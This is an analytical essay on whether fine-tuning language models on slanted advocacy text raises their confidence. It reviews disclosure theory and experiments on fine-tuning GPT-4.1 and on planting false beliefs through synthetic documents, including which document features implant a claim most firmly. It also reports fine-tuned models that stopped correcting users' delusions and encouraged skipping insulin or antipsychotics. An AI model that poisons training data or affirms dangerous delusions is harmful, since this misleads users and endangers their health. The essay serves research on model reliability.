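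In the lower rows of the table, the advocate's case for harm lowers the probability of harm below its starting value. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) explains it by modelling listeners who allow for a speaker's hidden agenda. These listeners reason that if this is the best evidence the advocate could find, the rest is presumably worse. In a comment on the 2007 essay, Yudkowsky adds that belief should rise while such a speaker keeps producing points and drop when the speaker stops, because stopping rules out further points.

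Economists have studied the same problem as a game between a sender and a receiver. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) uses the example of a prosecutor who presents only the evidence of guilt. Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, traces the theory to Grossman and Milgrom, who showed in 1981 that selective reporting fails if the receiver knows what evidence the sender holds. A sender with good evidence shows it, so the receiver assumes that anyone who withholds evidence has something worse. The sender with the next-best evidence then has a reason to show it too, and so on. Dye showed in 1985 that this reasoning fails when the sender might have no evidence, since silence could then be innocent.

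Gao extends the theory to senders with large datasets of unknown size. The sender's best strategy is to imitate, which means dropping observations until the rest look like the complete data from a more favourable world. In our example, fifteen studies of a harmless chemical would typically give six positives and nine negatives. If an advocate dropped five negatives, the remaining six positives and four negatives would match the typical result of ten studies of a harmful chemical. So an article that mentions some contrary studies may still be heavily selected. Gao also finds that the receiver's scepticism hurts honest senders who have little data, while senders with a lot of data can benefit from dropping some of it.

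Secrecy about the number of studies can also hurt the sender. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, consider a sender who announces one experiment and may then privately run more. If receivers are uncertain enough about the number of extra experiments, and the sender would gain from reporting selectively, the sender does worse than if they could commit to running only the announced experiment. All these results assume that receivers reason about the sender's motives, and they change when receivers don't.

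### Propagandists who share only real results

In 1954 the American tobacco industry sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that stressed research favourable to smoking. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) built a simulation to test whether such a strategy could work without false data. Scientists choose between action A, which succeeds half the time, and action B, which succeeds slightly more often. Each scientist who thinks B is probably better tries it $n$ times per round, shares the results with neighbours in a network, and updates by Bayes' rule. Policymakers run no studies and instead update on reports from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who sees every result and passes on only real ones that favour A.

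In many of these simulations, the scientists became more than 99% confident in the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite. The propagandist relies on studies in which B does badly by chance. If B succeeds 55% of the time and each study has ten trials, about 26% of studies will show B failing more often than not. Twenty scientists testing B would produce about five such studies every round. With a thousand trials per study, the rate falls below 0.1%, and the propagandist has almost no such studies to share.

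Weatherall and colleagues describe the average movement of a policymaker's belief $B_t$ in the better action as a tug of war,

$$B_{t+1} = Y_P \times Y_S \times B_t,$$

where the scientists' contribution $Y_S$ is above 1 and the propagandist's contribution $Y_P$ is below 1. Policymakers did better when they listened to more scientists, when B was much better than A, and when studies were large. Adding scientists to the field often made things worse if policymakers still listened to the same number, because the extra scientists gave the propagandist more misleading results to pass on. When the propagandist was winning, a long scientific debate also made matters worse.

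In another version, the propagandist pays for new studies and publishes only the convenient ones. The best strategy was always to split the budget into the smallest possible studies. At the extreme, a propagandist with enough money for 1,000 trials would run 1,000 one-trial studies and publish only the failures. Weatherall and colleagues also replaced the propagandist with a "fair" journalist who favours neither side and reports one result for each every round. Policymakers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than if the journalist had reported results at random, because this false balance is also a form of selection.

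The policymakers in the model start out sceptical of B, with beliefs below 0.5, and don't adjust for filtering. They can also count a study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. Removing the double counting weakened the propagandist but left the general pattern in place. The failure to adjust for filtering matters more, since in the ten-study example a reader who knows the selection rule and the total number of studies can undo the selection completely. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policymakers might adjust how they update, but leave this to future work. The model therefore shows how selective sharing can affect a reader who trusts each report, on questions where studies are small and noisy. Its propagandist also always defends the false view. A one-sided advocate for the true view would lead readers to the right answer but make them more confident in it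 than the evidence warrants.

### Three routes from slanted text to a surer model

A language model doesn't explicitly do these calculations in training. Its loss covers only tokens in the text, so the four unreported negatives contribute nothing to it. Slanted text could still make a model more confident in at least three ways.

One is frequency matching. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes a language model as a smoothed version of the distribution of its training text. Suppose slanted articles make up a share $s$ of the text on some question and assert harm 90% of the time, while the other articles assert it 30% of the time. A model that matches the text will assert harm with probability

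$$0.9s + 0.3(1-s).$$

Raising $s$ from 0.2 to 0.6 increases this from 0.42 to 0.66 without any new study. Ten reprints of one article count as much as ten articles on ten studies. A larger model wouldn't necessarily help. *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024) defines a good language model as one that faithfully approximates the distribution of text, so a good model by that definition would reproduce any slant in the distribution.

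A model might instead learn the findings and combine them sensibly but fail to allow for how they were selected, like the reader who reached 0.92. The evidence here comes from prompts, where models are poor at noticing what is missing. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) showed models either a complete or a partial list of a collection and asked whether the collection lacked a given item. With a plain prompt, three small models wrongly gave a definite "no" in 37%, 41% and 76% of the cases where the list did not cover the question. With explicit rules and step-by-step reasoning, one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, was right every time the text stated whether the list was complete or partial. When only the type of source implied that a list was partial, it got 22% of the partial cases right. Advocacy-toned text is closer to the second situation, since advocates seldom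 say what they have left out.

Models may miss omissions because their attention mechanism has nothing to attend to where text is missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models detected omissions much better when placeholders marked the gaps, which fits this explanation. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) applies the same explanation to models that check clinical notes for errors. Incomplete evidence can also raise confidence almost as much as complete evidence. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 science questions with supporting text. Its average stated confidence was 0.85 with no text, 0.94 with the full text and 0.93 with about half the sentences removed, although accuracy fell from 0.84 with the full text to 0.77 with the shortened text. GPT-3.5 is old, and the removed sentences did not all favour one side. None of these experiments involved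 training, so they make it plausible that a model would miss selection in its training text but do not demonstrate it.

The remaining route is author inference. It is easier to predict how a document continues if you know what kind of person wrote it. Andreas demonstrated this with an invented encyclopedia that had three types of author: some believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and some believed both. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of its articles without author labels. After five propositions, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for one type, the network produced that type's beliefs 89% of the time. Andreas also cites Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million product reviews and found a single neuron that tracked whether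 the reviewer was positive or negative. Changing the neuron's value changed the sentiment of the text the network wrote.

We can write a model's output as a mixture over possible authors $a$:

$$P(\text{text} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_a P(a \mid \text{context})\,P(\text{text} \mid a, \text{context}).$$

Fine-tuning on an advocate's prose may teach the model facts about the topic, or it may raise $P(\text{advocate})$, the weight the model gives to writing like an advocate, in every context. Suppose an advocate uses one hedge per hundred words and a cautious scientist uses four. If $P(\text{advocate})$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the model's expected number of hedges per hundred words falls from 3.7 to 2.5. Hedging would also fall on any other subject where the advocate hedges less than the scientist.

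The three routes make different predictions.

| Route | Stated probability | Hedges | Unrelated topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency matching | Moves little unless the text contains probabilities, though the claim itself becomes more likely with every copy | Fall on the trained topic to match the text | Little change, except where the wording overlaps |
| No allowance for selection | Rises with each new one-sided finding, even in calm prose; copies add nothing | Fall only as far as the probability rises | No change, unless the same findings bear on them |
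| Author inference | Moves towards an advocate's answer, even without a new finding | Fall when the tone is confident | Similar certainty and side-taking wherever such an author would have a view |

An experimenter can separate the routes by varying selection and tone independently. Calm text that omits all the negative studies should raise the model's stated probabilities if the model fails to allow for selection. Alarmed text that reports every study should raise them only through author inference, though frequency matching would still make the model hedge less. Repeating one article many times isolates frequency matching. Graham and colleagues changed only the tone of food-safety answers and saw less pushback against delusions. This result fits author inference best, because the answers contained no findings about delusions. The routes can operate together, so a result that fits one does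 not exclude the others.

### Why a capable model might not shift

Author inference is also a reason to expect no shift. A model that tracks who says what can learn from advocacy-toned text that advocates say chemicals are harmful, and still answer as a careful scientist would. In the mixture above, training would change $P(\text{text} \mid \text{advocate})$ but not the weight on the advocate in ordinary conversation. Such a model could even treat a weak one-sided case as evidence against the case's conclusion, as a Bayesian reader would.

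Language models can discount what motivated speakers say in simple settings. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models short scenarios in which people with different incentives and degrees of closeness to the listener recommended a product. GPT-4o's judgements correlated at 0.91 with those of a rational model that took GPT-4o's own ratings of each speaker's trustworthiness and incentives as inputs. But when they used 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, the correlations for three models fell below 0.2. Telling the models to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives raised the correlations to 0.31 at best. The models did worse on longer transcripts. The models tested date from 2024, so current ones may do better, but an advocate's article resembles the sponsored segments more than the short scenarios.

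People discount sources too. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites a study in which research lost credibility once people learned it was privately funded. However, *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) found in simulations that discounting good evidence delays a correct consensus. Yudkowsky likewise warns against using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to ignore unwelcome facts. In the ten-study example, a model that ignored the advocate's reports would stay at 0.5 when the right answer was 0.69.

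To reach 0.69, a model needs a rough estimate of how many studies exist, which pretraining may have supplied. If the model has already learned all ten results, its confidence should not change when fine-tuning presents six of them again. The model also needs some sign that the text comes from an advocate, and fine-tuning can remove that sign. When the training examples pair a user's question with an advocate's answer in the assistant's place, there is no separate speaker to discount, and the model learns to give the advocate's answer as its own.

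## Fine-tuning experiments with slanted but defensible text

Graham and colleagues ran the experiments closest to training on an advocate's answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on small sets of slanted answers and then questioned it about subjects those answers never mentioned. The model's answers shifted on most of those subjects, an effect they call ideological generalisation. They measured which side the model took, how it wrote and how firmly it corrected users, but not how sure it was, so their results are only indirect evidence about confidence.

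### How the datasets and scores worked

Claude, a model from a different company, wrote nearly all the training answers. For most datasets, it answered each question from several standpoints in a single response, so the versions of a dataset have the same questions but differ in stance or voice. The team read every answer, and every dataset passed OpenAI's moderation check. Each training example contained only a question and an answer, not the instructions that had described the standpoint to Claude.

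Each dataset of 50 to 200 examples produced one fine-tuned model, after four passes through the data. To measure a change, the team put the same prompts to the fine-tuned model $m_{\mathrm{ft}}$ and the original $m_{\mathrm{base}}$. GPT-4.1 then acted as judge and scored every answer from 0 to 1 on a scale such as right-wing to left-wing. The shift on a prompt $p$ is

$$\Delta(p) = \bar{s}(p, m_{\mathrm{ft}}) - \bar{s}(p, m_{\mathrm{base}}),$$

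where $\bar{s}$ is the average score over repeated answers, usually five. Averaging $\Delta$ over the prompts on one subject gives the shift for that subject. The published confidence intervals cover variation between prompts. They do not cover how much the results would change if the team fine-tuned again on the same data.

### Food-safety advice in a wellness voice

One family of datasets contains three sets of answers to the same 100 questions about food safety. Food-Scientist is accurate and technical. The team designed Food-Scientish to keep the same content but use the voice of a wellness magazine, with talk of pure and compromised food. Food-Pseudo is openly false, and one of its answers recommends trusting the senses over a thermometer. The judge scored each model's answers on other subjects from 0 (scientific) to 1 (credulous).

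| Subject of the questions | GPT-4.1 before training | Shift, Food-Scientist | Shift, Food-Scientish | Shift, Food-Pseudo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.10 | −0.05 | +0.48 | +0.88 |
| General science | 0.06 | −0.03 | +0.24 | +0.91 |
| Hiring | 0.16 | −0.12 | +0.46 | +0.77 |
| Architecture | 0.24 | −0.19 | +0.53 | +0.71 |
| Hobbies, games and practical skills | 0.34 | −0.27 | +0.27 | +0.59 |

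Much of the 0.48 rise on health may reflect a change in writing style. The judge was told to score style, ignore correctness, and treat warm, aspirational wording and words such as "toxins" and "holistic" as signs of credulity, so a model that gave sound advice in the style of a wellness magazine would score high. The scores on hobbies and games support this reading, since those questions offer little to be credulous about. Food-Scientish ended at 0.61 on them, slightly above its 0.58 on health. Food-Scientist's score on hobbies fell by 0.27, presumably because it had begun to discuss them in technical language.

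The pushback score depends less on vocabulary. The team wrote 40 prompts in which a user describes a delusion or a dangerous plan, such as skipping chemotherapy, and the judge scored each answer from 0 for full agreement to 1 for firm correction. Food-Scientish's average dropped from 0.74 to 0.58, from the band that the judge's instructions label "clear pushback" to "gentle correction". When a user blamed a 5G tower for intrusive thoughts, the original model firmly corrected the mistake, while Food-Scientish offered sympathy and called the user's wish to take decisive action understandable. Food-Pseudo fell to 0.10 and encouraged a user who was skipping insulin, while Food-Scientist rose to 0.82. Food-Pseudo also lost 16 percentage points on a test of school mathematics, but Food-Scientish stayed within one point of the original, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain its softer corrections.

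Lower pushback doesn't mean higher confidence, though. The right response to a delusion is a firm one, so a model that stops correcting users has become less sure of a well-established answer or less willing to voice it. A model that had only become vaguer would also lose pushback, because the judge's scale scores hedged answers below gentle corrections.

The comparison also doesn't isolate tone as cleanly as intended. Graham and colleagues print one of the 100 questions, about how fast bacteria grow in perishable food. The Food-Scientist answer warns that *Listeria* can keep multiplying in a refrigerator. The Food-Scientish answer omits this warning and most of the technical detail, and adds first-person habits such as always checking the fridge with a thermometer. The two answers therefore differ in the selection of facts as well as in tone, so tone may not account for all of the effect.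 One example can't show how often this happened across the other 99 questions.

### Selling supplements with true claims

Supplement-Promo combines selection with a confident tone, so it is the dataset most like the advocacy in real marketing. Its answers also keep to doses within the range that studies have tested, but they select and stress research-backed claims to sell a product. The tone varies more than the label suggests. One answer says that collagen's effect on skin is real but not huge, gives the dose, and then offers to send the customer a pouch. Another greets a bride-to-be in capital letters and recommends a bundle of five products.

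The resulting model scored 0.59 on pushback, and it endorsed a user's decision to stop taking antipsychotics even though the user described grandiose delusions. Its mathematics score did not fall. Some of the sales habit carried over to politics, where an answer attacking landlords ended by asking whether the user wanted to join a housing reading group. This looks like either author inference or copying of a common ending. Graham and colleagues did not score this model for credulity or ask how sure it was that collagen works, which is where one would most expect overconfidence.

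### One-sided economics in a calm voice

The economics datasets come closer to selective use of evidence without a heated tone. They contain answers to 200 technical questions, such as what determines the best tax base. On that question, Econ-Right stresses that taxes on capital discourage investment, while Econ-Left stresses that well-designed taxes on wealth and capital gains need not cause massive avoidance. Both answers appeal to empirical evidence, and economists disagree about how to weigh it. Econ-Balanced covers efficiency, fairness and administrative cost, and notes that estimates vary. All three datasets use dry academic prose, and the instructions given to Claude forbade partisan slogans and any mention of parties or politicians.

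Fine-tuning on these answers moved the model by about 0.20 to the right or left, averaged over ten subjects such as health, education and criminal justice. The largest shift was 0.32 to the right, on criminal justice. Answers about shopping and work preferences also moved, while answers about hobbies hardly changed. Although the training text was calm in tone, some answers became extreme. Econ-Right became more likely to repeat claims about race and intelligence, and Econ-Left's answers became more open to political violence.

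These economics results have better support than the food results, which nobody rescored. Judges from three other model families rescored the economics answers, and their shifts correlated at 0.98 or more with the original ones, though the sizes differed. With GPT-4o as the judge, the rightward shift was 0.14 and the leftward one 0.24. Answers to a set of Pew Research Center survey questions, which need no judge, also moved in the expected directions.

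Another test, which used no judge, comes closest to measuring confidence. Each model chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option on 159 questions, with the options shown in both orders. GPT-4.1 chose the left-leaning option 70% of the time, Econ-Right 42% and Econ-Left 86%. Reversing the order changed the majority choice on 18% of the questions for GPT-4.1, 40% for Econ-Right and 4% for Econ-Left. A choice that depends on which option comes first is probably not a firm one. Training that agreed with GPT-4.1's existing lean therefore seems to have made its choices firmer, while training against that lean made them less firm. If contested science works the same way, advocacy-toned text would make a model more confident mainly where the text agrees with what the model learned in pretraining. This is a guess based on a handful of models, but it would be easy to test.

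Even the balanced answers in Econ-Balanced shifted the model to the right, by 0.05 on average and by 0.11 on criminal justice. Graham and colleagues conclude that balanced economics still has right-wing implications relative to GPT-4.1. However, the original model averaged about 0.58 on the judge's scale, where 0.5 is neutral, so the shift brought it closer to neutral. A change after fine-tuning is therefore not necessarily a bias, and a drop in confidence is not necessarily an error if the model was overconfident before.

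The academic voice seems to be part of the cause. When Claude rewrote the balanced answers in the plain style of a chat assistant, keeping their arguments, the average shift shrank to 0.02. But the balanced training also weakened the model's resistance to far-right views. On prompts that invite such views, its resistance score fell from 0.86 to 0.71, more than halfway to Econ-Right's 0.60.

The same rewriting weakened the slanted datasets' effect by the judge's measure, to 0.13 rightward and 0.16 leftward. But in the forced choices, the rewritten Econ-Right moved the model by 37 percentage points, compared with 27 for the academic version. The friendlier style may have made the answers sound more neutral while the model's choices moved just as far, so a developer who judged slant by reading a few answers could miss the shift.

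Claude's prose may also be unusually uniform, so the team ran a smaller test on human-written questions and answers published by think tanks. Of these, 147 came from right-leaning organisations such as the Heritage Foundation and 92 from left-leaning ones such as the Center for American Progress. The right-leaning text shifted the model 0.07 to the right, and the left-leaning text shifted it 0.11 to the left. The share of highly extreme answers to provocative prompts rose from 0.4% to 24.7% after the right-leaning text and to 5.1% after the left-leaning text. The material was openly political and overlapped with some of the test topics, so the test is weaker evidence about spread to unrelated topics, but it does show that ordinary published advocacy can have the effect.

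### Is it the selection or the tone?

The team measured pushback for every dataset in the table below, which allows a rough comparison of selection and tone.

| Training text | Slant in content | Voice | Pushback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | – | – | 0.74 |
| Food-Scientist | None intended | Technical | 0.82 |
| Food-Scientish | None intended | Wellness magazine | 0.58 |
| Supplement-Promo | Selected true claims | Sales | 0.59 |
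| Econ-Right | Right-leaning | Academic | 0.82 |
| Econ-Left | Left-leaning | Academic | 0.82 |
| Econ-Right-Applied | Right-leaning | Business advice | 0.51 |
| Econ-Left-Applied | Left-leaning | Business advice | 0.73 |
| Food-Pseudo | False claims | Wellness | 0.10 |

In most rows, voice seems to matter more than selection. One-sided economics in an academic voice made the model firmer with deluded users, and accurate food advice in a soothing voice made it softer. The business datasets, built from 62 practical finance questions, don't fit this pattern. They share a voice, but pushback fell to 0.51 after training on the right-leaning answers and barely changed after training on the left-leaning ones. Only one model was trained on each dataset, so it is unclear how much of that gap is due to chance.

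### Prompting, dilution and a smaller model

Graham and colleagues also tested whether slanted examples have an effect without training. They put five question-and-answer pairs into the prompt of the original GPT-4.1 and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on every topic. On economics, prompting shifted the model rightward by 0.21, compared with 0.26 for fine-tuning. On the ten other subjects, the right-leaning examples had almost no average effect, while fine-tuning on Econ-Right moved the model by 0.20. Left-leaning examples produced about three quarters of the fine-tuning effect. For the wellness voice, prompting raised credulity on health by 0.14 and fine-tuning raised it by 0.49. The comparison is somewhat unequal, because the prompt held only five examples, while fine-tuning used a hundred or more, each seen four times. Still, experiments that only put slanted text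 in a prompt may understate the effect of training on it, even if they are useful as a preview.

When the team diluted each economics dataset with an equal number of ordinary assistant answers about programming, productivity and everyday tasks, the average rightward shift fell from 0.20 to 0.02. The leftward shift only halved, to 0.10, and remained significant on all ten subjects. The team attributes the difference to GPT-4.1's existing leftward lean, which the right-leaning text has to overcome. This explanation fits the forced-choice results, which were also more stable when the training text matched the model's lean.

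Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open-weight model from Google, moved much less. Econ-Right shifted it by 0.04 and Econ-Left by 0.09. Econ-Balanced shifted it 0.06 to the right, more than Econ-Right did, so the right-leaning content had no visible effect of its own on this measure. The team adjusted only a small set of added parameters in Gemma. Larger adjustments and longer training increased the effect, so the limited training may explain part of the difference. The team scored the food-trained Gemma models only on the political scale, where Food-Scientish made no reliable difference, so the credulity and pushback results come only from GPT-4.1.

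### A stable average can hide a shift

An experiment on false claims shows how the usual tests can miss such changes. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) built FrameRef, a dataset of short factual claims with known answers. A language model rewrote each of about 192,000 claims in five framings, to sound authoritative, widely accepted, emotional, sensational or prestigious. For example, a claim about where a guitarist was born might open with "It is widely acknowledged that". A second model checked that each rewritten claim still made the same assertion, and the team discarded those that failed.

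The team then fine-tuned models to label claims as supported or refuted. Labelling the false claims in one framing as supported made the model accept far too many claims, so the team kept the correct labels and instead weakened the correction for false claims in the chosen framing, by giving each training example $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if the claim is false and in the chosen framing,} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

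with $\alpha = 0.3$ in the main experiments. A mistake on a false claim in an authoritative voice, for example, cost the model only 30% as much as any other mistake. This differs from training on slanted answers, but it resembles a dataset in which confident claims rarely meet a correction.

With the authoritative framing, the probability that Llama 3.1 8B assigned to "supported" on false claims rose from 0.532 to 0.585. Balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on true claims and on false ones, barely changed, from 0.536 to 0.541. Average confidence changed by only about two percentage points for both right and wrong answers. De Lima and colleagues describe this as a targeted shift that preserves calibration. Calibration did change little, but it was already poor. The model's accuracy was close to chance, yet its confidence was around 84% when it was right and 80% when it was wrong.

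The shift was also less targeted than the description suggests. Acceptance of false claims rose by 0.053 in the authoritative framing and by 0.047 to 0.056 in all the others, including the plain originals. The rise was similarly even for the other framings that raised acceptance. Llama had become slightly more accepting of everything. Balanced accuracy can hide this because a more accepting model does better on true claims and worse on false ones. Weakening the correction for a similar number of randomly chosen false claims raised acceptance by 0.109, about twice as much. The emotional framing lowered acceptance, and Mistral 7B, another open-weight model, became less accepting as $\alpha$ fell, so the direction of the effect depends on both the text and the model.

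Averages can hide a truly local shift even more easily. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 test questions, 50 of them about microplastics. It gives 0.8 on the other 950 and is right 80% of the time, and it gives 0.5 on microplastics, where half the claims are true. Its expected calibration error is zero. Fine-tuning on advocates' articles then raises its confidence on microplastics to 0.8 and changes nothing else. All 1,000 answers now fall in one bin, with accuracy

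$$\frac{950 \times 0.8 + 50 \times 0.5}{1000} = 0.785,$$

so the calibration error is 0.015. Few developers would worry about that, although the assistant is overconfident by 30 points on every microplastics question. They would see the problem only if they scored the topic separately.

Small shifts can also accumulate. De Lima and colleagues ran sequences of 100 claims in which accepting a claim brought up similar ones, as a recommendation system might. The authoritative-framing model fell 19 points behind its baseline on a cumulative log score, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. When the claims came in random order, it fell less than 5 points behind. The simulation exaggerates the effect somewhat, because accepting a false claim meant the next claim was also false.

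### What any fine-tuning does to confidence

Fine-tuning on neutral text would also change a model's confidence somewhat. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) sorted science questions by whether Llama 3 8B could already answer them, then fine-tuned it on equal-sized mixtures ranging from entirely familiar to entirely unfamiliar questions. Calibration got worse as the share of familiar questions rose. On familiar material, accuracy levelled off after about 200 training steps, but confidence kept rising until it averaged more than 85% for both right and wrong answers. Confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than after training on unfamiliar material (AUROC 0.77 versus 0.85).

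Advocates mostly repeat published findings, which were probably in a large model's pretraining data. The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that further training on such findings may raise the model's confidence, whether the text is slanted or neutral. They measured internal confidence on questions with agreed answers, so the size of the effect on contested questions is unknown. But without a comparison model trained on neutral text about the same findings, an experimenter could easily attribute a rise in confidence to the slant when it came from repeated exposure.

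The choice of confidence measure can also change the result. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested how well twelve internal measures rank good answers above bad ones, using six models on translation, question answering and mathematics. After fine-tuning, the ranking got worse in 112 of the 216 combinations of measure, model and task, and better in 104. This near-even split may be partly an artefact, because the analysis may have treated some measures of uncertainty as measures of confidence. That would explain why the changes for average token probability, which rises with confidence, and average token entropy, which rises with uncertainty, are nearly equal and opposite, such as +0.626 and −0.638 for one model on question answering. The ranking by token probability alone improved in 13 of the 18 pairs of model and task.

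A model's confidence scores can rank its answers better and still be too high. In the same experiments, token probabilities tended to rise with each pass through the data, even when answers got worse, while confidence measured by agreement between samples was more often too low. On some tasks, confidence was also slightly higher for outputs that resembled the training data. So after fine-tuning on any text about microplastics, a model's token probabilities might rise on microplastics questions because the wording is familiar. An experimenter should check stated confidence and agreement between samples before concluding that the model has become surer of a claim.

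Fine-tuning on scientific papers may affect wording and internal confidence differently. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) compared seven science-tuned models with the general models they were built from. Each model wrote paragraphs about 2,500 scholarly concepts. A program scored how certain the wording sounded, from 1 to 6, and the average log probability of the tokens measured internal certainty. As a group, the science-tuned models sounded surer but were less certain internally. The proposed explanation is that the models copied the assertive language of scientific papers without gaining the knowledge behind it, as frequency matching would predict.

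The evidence for this split is thin, however. The median scores for wording were 4.87 and 4.84, too close for a reader to notice the difference. By each model's average, only three of the seven pairs show both more assertive wording and lower internal certainty. Internal certainty fell in all four pairs with seven or eight billion parameters and rose in all three larger pairs, so the pattern may depend on size. Developers also used different data and training methods, which Abu Ahmad and colleagues could not control. Their study is best read as a reason to measure wording and internal confidence separately.

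### The missing experiment

None of these five studies trained a model on one-sided text about an open scientific question and then scored its confidence against expert grades. Graham and colleagues used this kind of text but measured slant, style and pushback instead of confidence. The other four measured some form of confidence, but on claims with known answers or after training on text that wasn't advocacy. Without a direct test, the size of any effect on calibration is unknown.

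The missing experiment would not be expensive. The 22 GPT-4.1 models in Graham and colleagues' main study used about 3.2 million training tokens in total, and Supplement-Promo used fewer than 40,000. An experimenter could write four versions of the same hundred findings about microplastics or diet (neutral, selective, alarmed, and both selective and alarmed) and train several models on each. The models would then give probabilities and free-form answers on claims experts had graded in advance, including some on topics absent from the training text.

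## Training studies on repetition, consistency, sources and confident wording

The datasets of Graham and colleagues differ in several ways at once, so their results can't show which features of a text a model learns. Other researchers have isolated some of those features by training models on invented facts or wrong arithmetic, which lets them control which claims appear in the training text and how often. Nearly all of these studies use claims that are plainly true or false, so they apply to contested questions only by analogy.

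### Planting a false claim

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how firmly training can implant a false claim in a model. Their method, synthetic document finetuning, trains a model on thousands of machine-written documents that all treat the claim as true. They began with several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true. A language model then listed kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, proposed specific documents of each kind, wrote them and revised each one once. The team finetuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

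They did this separately for 24 false claims in four classes.

| Class | Example of a planted claim |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's original training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its bid to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 |
| Events before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
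| Egregious falsehoods | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

Slocum and colleagues use the term "belief depth" for the degree to which a planted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge. They tested whether the model used the claim in related tasks, whether it kept to the claim when challenged, and whether its activations resembled those for true statements. They trained one model on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The team also challenged models by telling them they had just been fine-tuned on something false, and by having a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

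Most planted claims outside the egregious class held up well on the tasks and the challenges. Claims placed in the prompt also affected the model's answers, but the model often dropped them when challenged. Egregious claims were fragile even after training. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, yet could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Another model, Qwen3-32B, reversed its first conclusion about its planted claims in at most about 10% of cases when made to reason at greater length.

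This kind of training can also damage a model's judgement on other subjects. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained each of 25 copies of Qwen3-8B on one false fact, using 10,000 documents per copy. The trained copies were worse than the original at telling real people, places and things from invented ones, such as a non-existent river. Their scores on three standard ability tests did not fall, so an ordinary benchmark would miss this change too. The training text was false, so the damage may not occur with text whose individual claims are warranted.

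These tests provide evidence about which side a model takes, but none of them measured how sure the model was or how sure it sounded. In most of Slocum and colleagues' tests, another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the team discarded ambiguous answers. Suppose a model hedges in 80 of 100 answers and favours the false claim in 15 of the other 20. Its score is 75%, because the hedged answers are discarded. If training cuts the hedged answers to 20, and 60 of the remaining 80 favour the false claim, the score is still 75%, even though the model hedges far less.

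### Which documents worked best

To find out what made the documents effective, Slocum and colleagues started with a deliberately poor set. These documents contradicted the described world in places, supported the claim only vaguely and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as unfilled placeholders for names. The team then had Claude revise them to fix one of these problems at a time. Removing the contradictions and stating the claim more clearly and directly each strengthened the planted belief substantially, while making the documents more realistic had much less effect.

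Advocacy-toned text should be consistent, because advocates leave out findings that conflict with the rest of what they present. It is often less direct. The advocate's passage about arterial plaque, for example, only implies that plastic causes heart attacks. If the results carry over, a model should learn the causal claim less firmly from such a passage than from one that asserts it outright. An advocate who stays within the evidence might therefore have little effect on a model's answer about causation, while still affecting how often the model mentions the association.

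With training sets of 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, belief in a planted claim typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens. The supplement marketing that softened GPT-4.1's corrections of users was at least 25 times shorter. The models and outcomes differ too much for a strict comparison, but a model's manner may be easier to change than its answers about facts. An experimenter who trained a model on a hundred advocacy-toned passages might see hedges disappear while the stated probabilities did not change, and wrongly conclude that selection has no effect.

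Repetition can largely replace new text when the claim is plausible, as frequency matching predicts. Slocum and colleagues also cut the number of distinct documents while keeping the number of training steps fixed, so the model saw each document more often. This did not lower the belief rate for the more plausible claims. For one egregious claim, going from 40,000 distinct documents to 2,000 lowered it from 80% to 50%.

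The variety of training documents affects how widely a claim influences a model's answers. The team varied the number of different prompts used to generate the documents while holding the total at 40,000. Paraphrases of a single description were enough to change answers to direct questions, but models trained on more varied documents did much better on indirect tests, such as the bakery's budget. A claim about microplastics in news stories, product pages and patient leaflets may therefore affect a model's advice on a topic like kitchenware more than the same number of near-copies of one article.

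### Claims that start out plausible

The effect of prior plausibility is the strongest reason to expect these results to matter for advocacy. Before any training, Slocum and colleagues gave the model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false option. On most tests, this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well training later planted each claim ($r^2$ near 0.6). The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, predicted success less well.

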